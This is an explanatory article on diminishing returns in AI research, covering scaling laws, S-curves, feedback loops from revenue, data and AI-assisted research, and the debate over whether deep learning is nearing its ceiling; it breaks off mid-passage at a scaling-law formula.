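# Diminishing returns in AI research and whether deep learning or digital computing is near its ceiling

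## Diminishing returns, ceilings and feedback loops: the basic ideas

Diminishing returns occur when each additional unit of an input (money, computing power, researchers' time) produces less improvement than the one before. They have long been a feature of artificial intelligence (AI). Today's AI relies on deep learning, which trains large networks of simple computing units on examples, and on the digital chips that do the arithmetic. Companies have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to deep learning and these chips. How much more improvement can this spending produce, and will the improvement eventually stop?

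Some forecasters think technology contains large feedback loops that people have barely begun to use, and that neither deep learning nor the digital computer is close to its limits. Others think deep learning is nearly exhausted. Still others expect it to keep advancing, but only while spending keeps growing. All accept that returns diminish, but they disagree about how fast, what offsets the decline, and where it ends.

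### Three claims that sound alike

"Returns diminish", "progress is slowing" and "a ceiling is near" are separate claims, but people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

Returns diminish when each additional unit of input brings less improvement than the one before. The economist Scott Sumner gave an everyday example on Econlib in November 2024. Someone who has absorbed ten well-chosen economics textbooks knows a good deal of economics. Absorbing a hundred more would surely not multiply that knowledge by ten, and Sumner doubted it would even double it.

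Whether progress is slowing is a question about the calendar: how much improvement arrives per year. If inputs grow fast enough, yearly progress can hold up even while each unit of input buys less and less. And a ceiling is a level that a method or machine cannot pass however much input it gets. Progress can be quick right up to a ceiling, or painfully slow with no ceiling anywhere. (A company that runs out of money has not hit a ceiling in this sense, though from outside the two might look the same for a while.)

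In his post, Sumner cited press reports that OpenAI's next model was falling short of the company's hopes, and took them as a sign of diminishing returns. The pseudonymous writer gwern replied in the comments that returns in AI had diminished from the start, and that developers had measured the decline and used it to plan their models. Gwern thought the reports mattered because they suggested that models were doing worse than the known curve of diminishing returns predicted.

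### How developers make a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed a network an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters (the strengths of its internal connections) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The result is called a base model. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts.

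The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* how developers score such a model. Given the first three words of "I really like chocolate", the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and its score is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of one in four scores 1.39, one in two scores 0.69, and certainty scores zero. The model's pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity, is its average score over a large amount of text it has not seen, and a lower loss is better.

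In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), developers give the model problems and reward it for good answers or completed tasks. Mathematics and programming suit this well because a computer can check the answers. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model its knowledge and the later training helps it access that knowledge. Similarly, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of the other techniques harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

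Finally, a finished model can use more computation on each answer, usually by writing out a long chain of reasoning first. *GPT-6 Astra*, a page by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports tests of that OpenAI model, released in September 2026, at five levels of effort. Going from the lowest level to the highest raised the cost per task from $1.42 to $6.24 and the time from 3.6 minutes to about 22.

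Returns diminish in the later stages too. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) points to a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Accuracy on competition mathematics rises along a fairly straight line as the model uses more computation, either in training or when answering. The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy requires a multiple of the computation that the last one did.

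### The scaling law

For pretraining, researchers can state the decline precisely. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training), its parameters or its data. In terms of compute it usually has this form:

L = E + A·C^(−α)

- L is the pretraining loss.
- E is the irreducible loss, the part that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. After "I really like", even a perfect predictor could not be sure of "chocolate".
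- C is the training compute.
- A is a positive constant that sets how large the rest of the loss is at a given amount of compute.
- α (alpha) is a positive exponent that sets how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows.

The term A·C^(−α) is the reducible loss, the only part that more compute can lower. E sets a strict ceiling on prediction. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, identify it with the entropy of natural text, meaning the unpredictability of the text itself. Nothing else in the formula stops improvement, since enough compute can always halve the reducible loss again. However, the formula summarizes past experiments. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local empirical model and warns that the exponent can change from one regime to another.

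Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.05. Ten times the compute then leaves 10^(−0.05), or about 89%, of the reducible loss. To halve the reducible loss, compute has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million.

By most standards this is a terrible return on added compute. Forethought inverts the formula to show that the compute required rises as the twentieth power of the accuracy wanted. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable when the compute it needs grows that fast.

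### Why progress can continue anyway

Developers have offset the decline by buying more compute, and researchers have offset it by finding ways to get more out of that compute. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so it doubles if a new method needs half the compute for the same result. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

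The work of Hoffmann and colleagues is an example of an efficiency gain, because they found a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated how much less compute the new balance would need to match the loss achieved with the old one. The estimated saving was 1.75-fold for a model on the scale of GPT-2 (2019) and fourfold for one on the scale of Google's much larger PaLM (2022).

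Suppose, then, that compute grows 5 times a year and algorithmic efficiency 2 times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives about 5 for the compute of the largest training runs and somewhere between 2 and 6 for efficiency, so the example sits at the cautious end. Effective compute grows tenfold a year, and a millionfold increase takes about six years:

| Year | Effective compute | Reducible loss left | Loss removed that year | Loss removed per unit of compute added |
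|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | – | – |
| 1 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.109 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.79 | 0.097 | 0.0011 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.086 | 0.0001 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.061 | 0.00000007 |

The last column is what people mean by diminishing returns, and it falls by a factor of about eleven every year. Yearly progress, in the column beside it, shrinks by only 11% a year, and does not shrink at all as a share of the remaining loss. The same six years therefore look very different depending on whether one measures the return on spending or the improvement in the models.

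The example also shows how progress could slow without any change in the law. If compute doubled each year instead of growing fivefold, and efficiency kept improving at the same rate, halving the reducible loss would take ten years. If compute stopped growing, it would take twenty. Lu (2026) concludes in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* that diminishing returns are best understood as a growing need for power, hardware and time, which the field can meet only if hardware, algorithms and systems keep getting more efficient.

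Gains in algorithmic efficiency do not normally change how quickly returns diminish. In the formula, doubling efficiency has the same effect as lowering A by about 3%, and it leaves α unchanged. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that this holds generally for present language models: generic mechanisms fix the exponents, while the coefficients depend on data and design and can still be improved. They think other kinds of model might have better exponents. Finding such a model would be worth far more than another doubling of efficiency, because its advantage would grow with compute.

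The exponent of 0.05 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which fitted its curves without E, although it noted that the loss must flatten out before it reaches zero. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted one family of models with and without E, and the exponent for model size changed by nearly a factor of two. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) includes E, at a loss of about 1.87 on a standard set of web text, and finds an exponent of about 0.35 for both model size and data. With equal exponents, the best use of extra compute is to grow model size and data in step, each as the square root of compute, so the exponent for compute is half of 0.35, or about 0.18. At 0.18, halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute, and the six years in the example become less than two.

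A fit with a floor, E, has a larger exponent partly because it treats less of the loss as removable, so the larger exponent is less encouraging than it seems. Curves with and without a floor can look alike over the range that researchers have tested but diverge widely beyond it, since one flattens out at E and the other keeps falling. An estimate of how steep the returns are therefore depends on where the ceiling lies, and it is hard to estimate either one alone.

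A small drop in loss can also accompany a large gain in ability. Forethought notes that GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3, and that each step was a very noticeable leap. With an exponent of 0.05, a 70-fold increase in compute removes only 19% of the reducible loss. The formula does not measure how useful a given drop in loss is to someone using the model.

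### S-curves

Many technologies improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a limit, so a graph of their performance over time is S-shaped. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of passenger aircraft, whose speed climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

The simplest mathematical version is the logistic curve, y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))). Here y is performance, t is time, K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and m is the midpoint, when performance reaches half the ceiling. Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth. A curve with twice the ceiling and a somewhat later midpoint has practically the same early stretch. Data from the steep early part are therefore little help in estimating the ceiling, and they give little support to confident predictions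 that progress will hit a wall or that it won't.

Progress in one technology can also consist of several stacked S-curves. When one method stops improving, another takes over, and the technology as a whole keeps improving. The same report mentions DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020 because new sequencing methods kept arriving.

Modern AI may improve along at least three separate curves, one each for pretraining, the RL stage and computation at the time of answering. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) interprets OpenAI's loss figures as showing that base models barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while progress came from the later stages, and that pretraining then picked up again. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found that capabilities began improving faster around the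 time developers started using more RL and more computation per answer.

A new curve may be short, though. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggested that the recent speed-up came from RL training catching up with pretraining in scale. That can happen only once, and afterwards the two have to grow together, so progress may end up less than a year ahead of the older trend.

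If progress in AI comes from a series of methods, each with its own curve, then the flattening of one method is weaker evidence that AI as a whole is flattening. But the same idea can be used to explain away any plateau by promising that another method will follow. Even when a new method is found, it may not be economical. Aircraft designers got past 500 knots with supersonic airliners, but those airliners were not profitable.

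### Flywheels

A flywheel is a feedback loop in which a technology's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. AI research has an obvious one, since models write training code, help to design chips and generate training data, all of which go into the next models. Forethought describes a financial loop in which profits from one generation of models could pay for training the next, until power, chip production or data runs short. To sustain that loop, revenue has to grow as fast as training costs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put leading training runs at about $500 million in compute and projected $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation.

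The existence of a loop does not mean that progress speeds up. For that, the gain from each turn must exceed the rate at which improvements get harder. Suppose the latest doubling of algorithmic efficiency took 12 months, and each new doubling takes 1.3 times as much work as the one before. With no feedback, the next three doublings take 15.6, 20.3 and 26.4 months. If each doubling also makes research 1.2 times faster, they take 13, 14.1 and 15.3 months. The flywheel is real and it helps a great deal, yet progress still slows. Only if each doubling makes research more than 1.3 times faster do the intervals begin to shrink: at 1.5 times they are 10.4, 9 and 7.8 months. (Economists put the same condition in terms of elasticities, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent.)

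Taken literally, that last case is impossible, because the intervals shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings, counting the first 12-month one, would fit into 90 months. Before then, either the improvements must get harder more quickly, or experiments and chips that the loop does not speed up must start to delay the research, or the method must reach its ceiling. A feedback loop can change how soon a technology reaches the top of its S-curve, but it raises the top only if it also produces a new method.

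## The view that large feedback loops are still mostly unused

The most optimistic of the three views holds that large feedback loops are still mostly unused and that current methods are far from their ceilings. It needs both claims, because feedback loops soon stop producing gains when the method is exhausted, and a method with a distant ceiling might take a century to approach it if nothing speeds up the work.

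In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025), who runs OpenAI, writes that the insights behind GPT-4 and the reasoning model o3 "will take us very far". He then describes several feedback loops. AI helps researchers build better AI, which he calls a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". The economic value of AI has started a "flywheel" of data-centre construction. Later, after people have built the first million robots the old-fashioned way, robots could mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories needed to make more robots, chip plants and data centres.

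Altman's company raises money on these prospects, which is a reason for some caution, but his essay did give dates. He expected systems capable of novel insights in 2026, and they arrived, most obviously in mathematics. He wrote that robots doing real-world tasks "may" follow in 2027. Nobody has yet built a supply chain that reproduces itself.

### How much room the method has

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought AI could advance much further, but his argument did not rely on feedback loops. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he gave odds above 80% that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what human minds do) would arrive within about half a century. He wrote that fifteen years earlier, people had called AGI distant because computers could not recognise images, play Go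 or write simple programs. Computers had since learned to do nearly all of those things, he argued, and sceptics struggled to name new barriers.

Soares listed the idea that AI tools would speed up AI research among the arguments he did not find "super compelling". When Joe Carlsmith, whose report he was reviewing, asked about feedback loops, Soares replied that the endgame has already begun by the time AI contributes much to AI research, and that the loop may only determine whether the endgame lasts three months or three years.

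Carlsmith was less sure that the barriers AI had overcome meant much. He pointed out that people keep designing tests around whatever AI cannot yet do, and that it still could not do a huge amount of human work. He compared AGI to emulating a human brain on a computer, a goal that may be less than half achieved after fifty years of impressive neuroscience.

Soares did name some signs to watch for, including good programming and good theorem proving, which he thought would be "a hair's breadth away from full AGI". Models can now do both. They finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day, and they have proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Either AGI is very near, or these skills have less to do with general intelligence than Soares thought.

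In *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, the pseudonymous writer porby (2022) argued that machine learning is an immature field because fairly crude trial and error still turned up large improvements. That rarely happens in a mature field, where engineers have already found the easy ones. One of porby's examples was the better balance between model size and amount of training text that Hoffmann and colleagues had just found. Porby saw this as a large gain in capability that anyone could copy, though many readers took it as news of a data shortage.

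Part of the argument was that the models were still crude. They spent a fixed amount of computation on each token and could not reliably do long division, yet they already captured much of what people call intelligence. Making them even slightly less crude might therefore bring further gains.

One reader, an AGI researcher, answered that every existing model relied on fast, intuitive thinking, and that the major hurdle was slow, deliberate thinking. About two years later, o1 and other reasoning models arrived. This partly supports porby, because a fairly simple change gave models much of the ability that an informed sceptic had said they lacked. The median date porby gave for strong general AI was 2030, so the main forecast is still unresolved.

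Scott Sumner argues the opposite in a post on Econlib. Around 1979 a professor told him that rational expectations, then a new idea in economics, would eventually produce much better models of the economy. Sumner doubted it because he thought economists had already built the most useful models the idea allowed, and he thinks the field has progressed little since. He concluded that in competitive fields the best applications of a new idea come quickly. A reader of porby's post made the same point about transformers, the network design behind today's language models, arguing that if a slightly better design were easy to find, somebody would have found it.

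Sumner and porby could both be right, since researchers may use up each idea quickly while new ideas keep coming. The optimistic view then depends on the supply of new ideas, and a count of past successes is weak evidence about that supply. Crude search has also failed before. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern (2022) recalls being keen on programs that automatically search for better network designs, which turned out to waste compute compared with simply making a standard network bigger.

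### Gwern's reply to the sceptics

Gwern replied to Sumner that what matters is how fast returns diminish, in AI as in computing generally. People now use more computing power to animate an icon in a browser tab than it took to put men on the moon, yet computers matter far more now than they did then. Gwern added that the rate for one input can depend on the others. Returns to data, for instance, diminish more slowly if developers can spend more compute extracting knowledge from each piece of text.

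Gwern has not always used the phrase "diminishing returns" consistently. *The Scaling Hypothesis* says that the jump in size to GPT-3 did not run into diminishing returns, which surprised most people, Gwern included. Read literally, that contradicts the later claim that returns have never stopped diminishing. The two statements are consistent under the definition in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, where the phrase means results worse than the known scaling laws predict.

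That definition is useful for diagnosing a failed training run, but it leaves out the more careful sceptic who thinks the law will hold exactly but following it will become unaffordable. Such a sceptic agrees with everything Gwern says here.

Gwern also asked what had gone wrong with the models that the press described as disappointing in late 2024. Training might have broken down. The models might have had only ten times GPT-4's compute, whereas earlier leaps took about a hundredfold increase. They might have predicted text as well as expected without becoming any more capable, or become more capable without users noticing. Each explanation would have had different implications for the future. If thezvi's reading of OpenAI's later figures is right, the reports reflected a real but temporary problem.

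Gwern's 2022 essay made many forecasts for the following two years, and by 2025 Gwern had added notes on how several had turned out.

| Forecast in 2022 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Automated theorem proving may be close to a sudden jump | It jumped; AI systems now prove long-open conjectures |
| Spending $10 million on a training run becomes ordinary | Leading runs cost about $500 million |
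| Somebody builds a good music generator | Suno and Udio did, and then faced lawsuits |
| Deep learning takes over the analysis of data in tables | Largely true, in Gwern's judgement |
| Big companies keep their models from the public for fear of bad publicity | Wrong; ChatGPT's popularity panicked them into releasing models |
| The largest vision models stop falling for images altered to fool them | Unproven; researchers moved on to other questions |
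| Models learn continually from new experience | Research supports the idea, but as of 2025 nobody used it in practice |

Gwern predicted the capabilities of larger models well but the behavior of companies badly. The forecast in the last row, which comes closest to describing a flywheel, had not come true by 2025.

### Revenue that pays for compute

The claim that the loop from revenue to compute is mostly unused means that AI revenue is still tiny compared with the value of the work AI could do. A chart in 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* shows yearly world output above $100 trillion by 2015. The yearly revenue of Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, is now less than 0.1% of that.

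The feedback loop between AI revenue and computing is already running. Rosenfeld (2026), in *A personal letter on transformative AI*, gives Anthropic's annualised revenue as $9 billion in December 2025 and, reportedly, $45 billion by about mid-May. By the end of October it was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Anthropic puts much of this money back into computing. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year.

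Forecasters have underestimated this loop before. In 2022 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the growth of training compute could not last long and might already be slowing, because training was expensive and chips were scarce. CSET examined a 600,000-fold rise between a model from 2012 and one from 2020, or a little over fivefold a year. The largest training runs are still growing at about that pace.

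Revenue does not yet pay for all of this. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, reports that the company's losses grew along with its sales, so investors are still helping to fund the loop.

Revenue growth may also be slowing. Anthropic added $36 billion to its annualised revenue between December and mid-May, and another $36 billion between mid-May and the end of October. That looks more like linear growth than exponential growth. If revenue kept climbing at that rate while compute spending kept quadrupling each year, compute spending would equal revenue in the autumn of 2027, at about $160 billion.

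Two intervals are weak evidence of a trend. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, describes a startling surge in the latest month alone, though growth may slow sharply, according to the same filing. Anthropic has still bet heavily on the loop. EconoTimes reports that $451.6 billion of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, is due by the end of 2030. That averages more than $100 billion a year, which exceeds the company's current revenue.

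A loop like this can also fail to start. In 2024 Gwern tentatively described China as such a case. By this account, Chinese companies had perhaps hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's H100 chips, but these were scattered in groups too small to train a leading model. Developers gave away similar models for almost no profit, so they had little reason to invest in anything bolder and would always trail by about six months.

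Gwern proposed some dated tests. One was whether, eighteen months later, people would choose a Chinese model for their hardest tasks because it was clearly better. They did not, and the best Chinese models are still some months behind. Another was where, six months later, the research result everyone was rushing to imitate would come from. The outcome counted against the sketch, because in early 2025 much of the field was copying R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

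### Data from use and from purpose-built tasks

For data, the flywheel argument is that better models help produce better training material. Users reveal where a model fails, and developers train the next one on those failures. Developers can also build tasks for a model to practise on.

Much of what people say about abundant data concerns text that already exists or can be bought, rather than feedback loops. Gwern argued that people who said around 2020 to 2022 that training text was running out were wrong. Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that most developers used, left out Twitter. Developers were training on a few million books, while by Gwern's estimate Google had scanned a few hundred million. They could also license newspaper archives, or pay struggling graduate students $20 an hour to write.

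If writers cost $20 an hour and produce a thousand words in that time, a billion dollars buys 50 billion words, while a few hundred million books of ordinary length contain tens of trillions. Commissioned writing therefore can't replace existing books, and is worth buying only for its quality or to cover subjects that nobody has written about.

A library of data is also finite. One of porby's readers compared the internet to coal, a store of "fossilized" intelligence that big models had burned to start an industrial revolution. The reader thought its limits would probably start to slow progress in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The data loop can avoid those limits only if models help create better material than they learned from.

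They can do that when an answer is easier to check than to produce. Suppose a model attempts a hard problem a hundred times and succeeds twice. If a computer can recognise the two successes, developers have two worked solutions that no person wrote. Gwern suggested something close to this in 2022, proposing that GPT-3 invent difficult questions, answer each one many times, and be trained on the answers that most attempts agreed on. Gwern also suggested describing a new task to a general-purpose model and letting it write the program that runs the task and gives out the rewards. Today's RL stage relies on the same kind of automatic checking.

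With a reliable checker, a model can go beyond its data. This weakens an objection from another of porby's readers, who thought that next-token predictors could learn only what was in their data. The reader wrote that training a model on 10^30 tokens about cooking would produce a very good predictor of recipes. The objection still has force for work that a computer can't check, such as judging how a recipe tastes.

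Learning from use is the part of the data loop that can most plausibly be called unused. The notes on Gwern's forecasts suggest that models have not normally learned from their work with users. A user may spend a week teaching a model an office's habits, but the next model learns them only if developers collect that data and train on it. A model that retained what users taught it would make the loop much faster. Nobody knows how much such a model would gain, and the age of the idea suggests that the engineering is difficult.

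### AI that helps with research and chips

The career advice organization 80,000 Hours says that the leading companies are trying to build a complete "digital worker" that can carry out open-ended tasks, which would include AI research. Altman reported in 2025 that scientists already felt two or three times more productive, although people are poor judges of their own speed. Models now write most of the code at the leading laboratories, so the feedback loop from AI to AI research is well under way.

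The unused part of the feedback loop is the work that still waits for people or experiments. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes less than twice as fast. Optimists take this as a sign of how much is left to automate.

The chip loop is slower. Engineers use AI for parts of chip design, but a new chip takes years to get from design to data centre, so any gain reaches AI developers late. The loop also works commercially, because demand for AI pays for larger production runs, and manufacturers learn to make chips more cheaply as they make more of them.

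porby's 2022 post considered what would follow if Nvidia's production rose another fivefold in three years. Within two quarters of 2023 Nvidia's data-centre revenue went from $4.28 billion to $14.51 billion, and porby decided that fivefold had been conservative. (Revenue also rises when prices do, so it is only a rough guide to the number of chips.)

Manufacturers learn by producing, so that learning stops when production stops. Gwern's example is the flooding of hard-drive factories in Thailand, after which drive prices never returned to their earlier downward trend. Gwern feared that a war over Taiwan would do the same to AI chips on a larger scale.

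### Whether the loops are strong enough

A feedback loop speeds up progress only if its gains outpace the growing difficulty of further improvements. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares these two effects in AI research.

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay on the limits of feedback loops, gives evolution as an older example. A fitter species becomes more numerous, so more useful mutations appear in it. Evolution also improves its own machinery, such as mutation rates and the choice of mates. Even with one feedback loop on top of another, evolution has not led to runaway growth. More often, a loop produces explosive growth until something stops it. Smartphone sales and capabilities grew rapidly together from 2010 until about 2015, when nearly everyone who wanted a smartphone had one.

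porby's evidence has a similar weakness. Large gains from crude search are what one would see early in a rich field, and also what one would see just before the easy gains ran out. The useful figure is the effort behind each gain. If a hundred researchers double algorithmic efficiency one year and it takes three hundred to double it the next, the yearly results look identical and the field is getting harder.

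A feedback loop may be unused because nobody has got round to it or because it isn't worth building. With hundreds of billions of dollars at stake, a loop that stays unused for years is more likely to be weak or hard to build than overlooked. This is only a presumption, since training models to reason at length was a minor line of work until 2024 and then became one of the main sources of progress.

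The feedback loops affect one another, so their effects can't simply be added together. Revenue pays for the chips that AI uses to do research, and that research produces the models that earn the revenue. While all the loops are running, each strengthens the others. They also depend on the same supply of chips and electricity, so a shortage of either would slow them all at once.

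## The view that deep learning is close to its limit

Feedback loops matter much less if deep learning is close to its limit. People who think it is make two claims. The first is that larger models and longer training cost a great deal and now bring little improvement. The second is that deep learning cannot produce some abilities, however much is spent, because a network that learns patterns from examples never acquires the understanding those abilities require. A cheaper way to train would answer the first claim but not the second.

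### The computing bill in 2020

Plenty of data supported the claim about cost before ChatGPT existed. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) examined 1,058 research papers in five areas to see how much computing each improvement in accuracy had taken.

They first calculated the minimum compute needed to improve performance. A statistical model's error generally falls no faster than one over the square root of the number of training examples, so halving the error takes at least four times as many examples. Deep networks do best with more parameters than examples, so the network must also grow about fourfold. Training compute depends on the product of the two, so it rises sixteenfold. If performance means the inverse of the error rate, compute therefore rises at least as the fourth power of performance.

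They blamed the flexibility that makes deep learning so good. In their simulation, the outcome depended on only 10 of 1,000 possible factors. A model restricted to the right 10 needed 15 observations to reach a certain accuracy, while a flexible model that considered all 1,000 needed 1,500 observations. A technique that pushes the flexible model to ignore most factors cut that to 175, but it reduced computing by much less than it reduced data. With enough data, though, the flexible model beat one whose designers had left out a relevant factor.

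The published results were steeper than the theoretical minimum:

| Area (benchmark) | Power of performance at which compute rises | Error in 2020 | Target | Estimated cost of reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (SQuAD 1.1) | 7.7 | 4.6% | 2% | $10 million |
| Image classification (ImageNet) | about 14 | 11.5% | 5% | $100 billion |
| Object detection (MS COCO) | about 50 | 46.7% | 30% | $10^15 |
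| English-French translation (WMT 2014) | about 50 | 54.4% | 30% | $10^15 |
| Finding names in text (CoNLL 2003) | about 50 | 6.5% | 2% | $10^35 |

For images, the error has to fall by a factor of 2.3, and 2.3^14 is about 100,000, which turns a $1 million training run into a $100 billion one. These estimates are loose. The exponent of 14 is based on the hardware that researchers reported using, while counting the arithmetic in each network gave an exponent of 9. Another curve fits the same papers about equally well and implies a cost of $10^19 for images.

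Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay such sums, and concluded that researchers would have to make deep learning far more efficient or move to other methods. A 100,000-fold increase turned out to be more feasible than it had seemed, at least for language models. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as in the earlier example, an increase of that size takes five years, though much of the growth comes from developers' willingness to spend more.

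Some of the targets were also odd. The 54.4% error for translation appears to be 100 minus a standard score that measures how much a translation's wording overlaps with a human translator's. A second human translator who chose different words would also have a high error rate.

### From a "wall" to the end of pure scaling

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the article "Deep learning is hitting a wall". He restated its main arguments in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025). Scaling laws measure how well a model predicts words, which he does not regard as comprehension. He also argues that they are only observations and might stop holding, much as Moore's law (the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip) began to slow. Altman and other leading figures in the field mocked him.

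By 2025 Marcus was making the narrower claim that pure scaling, by which he meant adding data and chips and changing little else, had failed to produce AGI. One of his examples was Grok 3, which xAI trained with 15 times the compute of Grok 2. When he used it, it generated a confident account of an earthquake in Montana that had never happened, and it could not label the basic parts of a bicycle.

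With the exponents given earlier, 15 times the compute removes between 13% and 39% of the reducible loss. A developer who trusted the scaling law would therefore have expected a better model that still made many mistakes. Grok 3 is evidence against the claim, made by some people Marcus quotes, that scale alone would produce AGI, but it doesn't show that returns had fallen below what the scaling law predicts.

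The essay *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* reports Marcus's later argument that anyone could see the leaps from GPT-1 to GPT-4 without a benchmark, whereas the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 took careful measurement to detect. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI released o1 and other models in between, so users saw the improvement gradually. Marcus wrote in 2025 that scaling may be part of the solution, but that reliable AI will probably need new ideas as well.

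Developers took Ilya Sutskever's doubts more seriously because he co-founded OpenAI and had been perhaps the most influential advocate of scaling. He told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued and that the field was back in an "age of wonder and discovery", according to *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall*, a November 2024 article in the newsletter Obsolete. He later said that researchers needed to return to "the age of research". His new company, Safe Superintelligence, had far less money than its rivals, so it stood to gain if people believed that ideas now mattered more than spending.

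Press reports about OpenAI's next model, Orion, supported his view. Staff said it improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and might be no better at programming than earlier models.

Obsolete concluded that pretraining was levelling off, but that this did not mean deep learning had hit a wall. The main reason was that o1 did better when it had longer to reason. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that in poker, letting a program think about a hand for 20 seconds helped as much as making its model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Sutskever did not think scaling was over either, and said that "scaling the right thing" mattered more than ever.

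### Small models that beat large ones

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argues in *On the slow death of scaling* that a model's size has become a poor guide to its quality. According to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, her examples include Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B, which outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. She found that smaller models consistently outperformed larger predecessors across two years of entries on a public leaderboard. She also points out that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, and their record on practical tasks is unclear.

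She compares newer small models with older large ones, so her comparisons mostly measure how much methods improved in between. A small model may also take a lot of compute to train, because training compute grows with the number of parameters times the amount of text. A model with a twentieth of the parameters that trains on four times as much text uses a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* explains that developers train small models for longer because they are cheaper to run. Meta used more training compute for Llama 3 70B than for Llama 2 70B, although the two models are the same size.

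Developers also use distillation, in which they train a small model to match a large one, for example on text the large one generated. A distilled model's success therefore depends partly on someone having paid for the large model.

Hooker's argument against adding parameters for their own sake is better supported. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, found that reported parameter counts had stayed near one trillion for three years while training compute kept rising. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B came close to Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

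Hooker also sat on the panel for AI100, a Stanford project that assesses the state of AI every five years. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) summarises the panel's November 2026 report, which found that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but is running into limits on data and compute, so the frontier is moving towards reasoning and computation done while the model answers. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the panel expects smarter algorithms and smaller models.

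The findings are less bleak than that headline suggests. The panel thinks good new text is scarce and frontier compute costs too much, which are complaints about inputs. It also wrote that if the current pace continues, the next five years should be as surprising as the last five.

### The forecast that large models will lose their lead

Neil Thompson, the lead researcher on the 2020 study, has since co-written a forecast about small models. According to MIT News's summary of a Wired story on the forecast, it may become harder to get leaps in performance from giant models, while efficiency gains make models running on modest hardware increasingly capable over the next decade.

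The study behind the forecast is *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025). It imagines two developers who both start by spending $1,000 on a training run. One never spends more, and the other raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from better chips, which multiply the compute a dollar buys by 1.4 a year, and from better algorithms, which multiply its value by 2.8. Effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year for the small developer and 14-fold for the large one. The loss of each follows a scaling law:

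L = 1070·C^(−0.155) + 1.7

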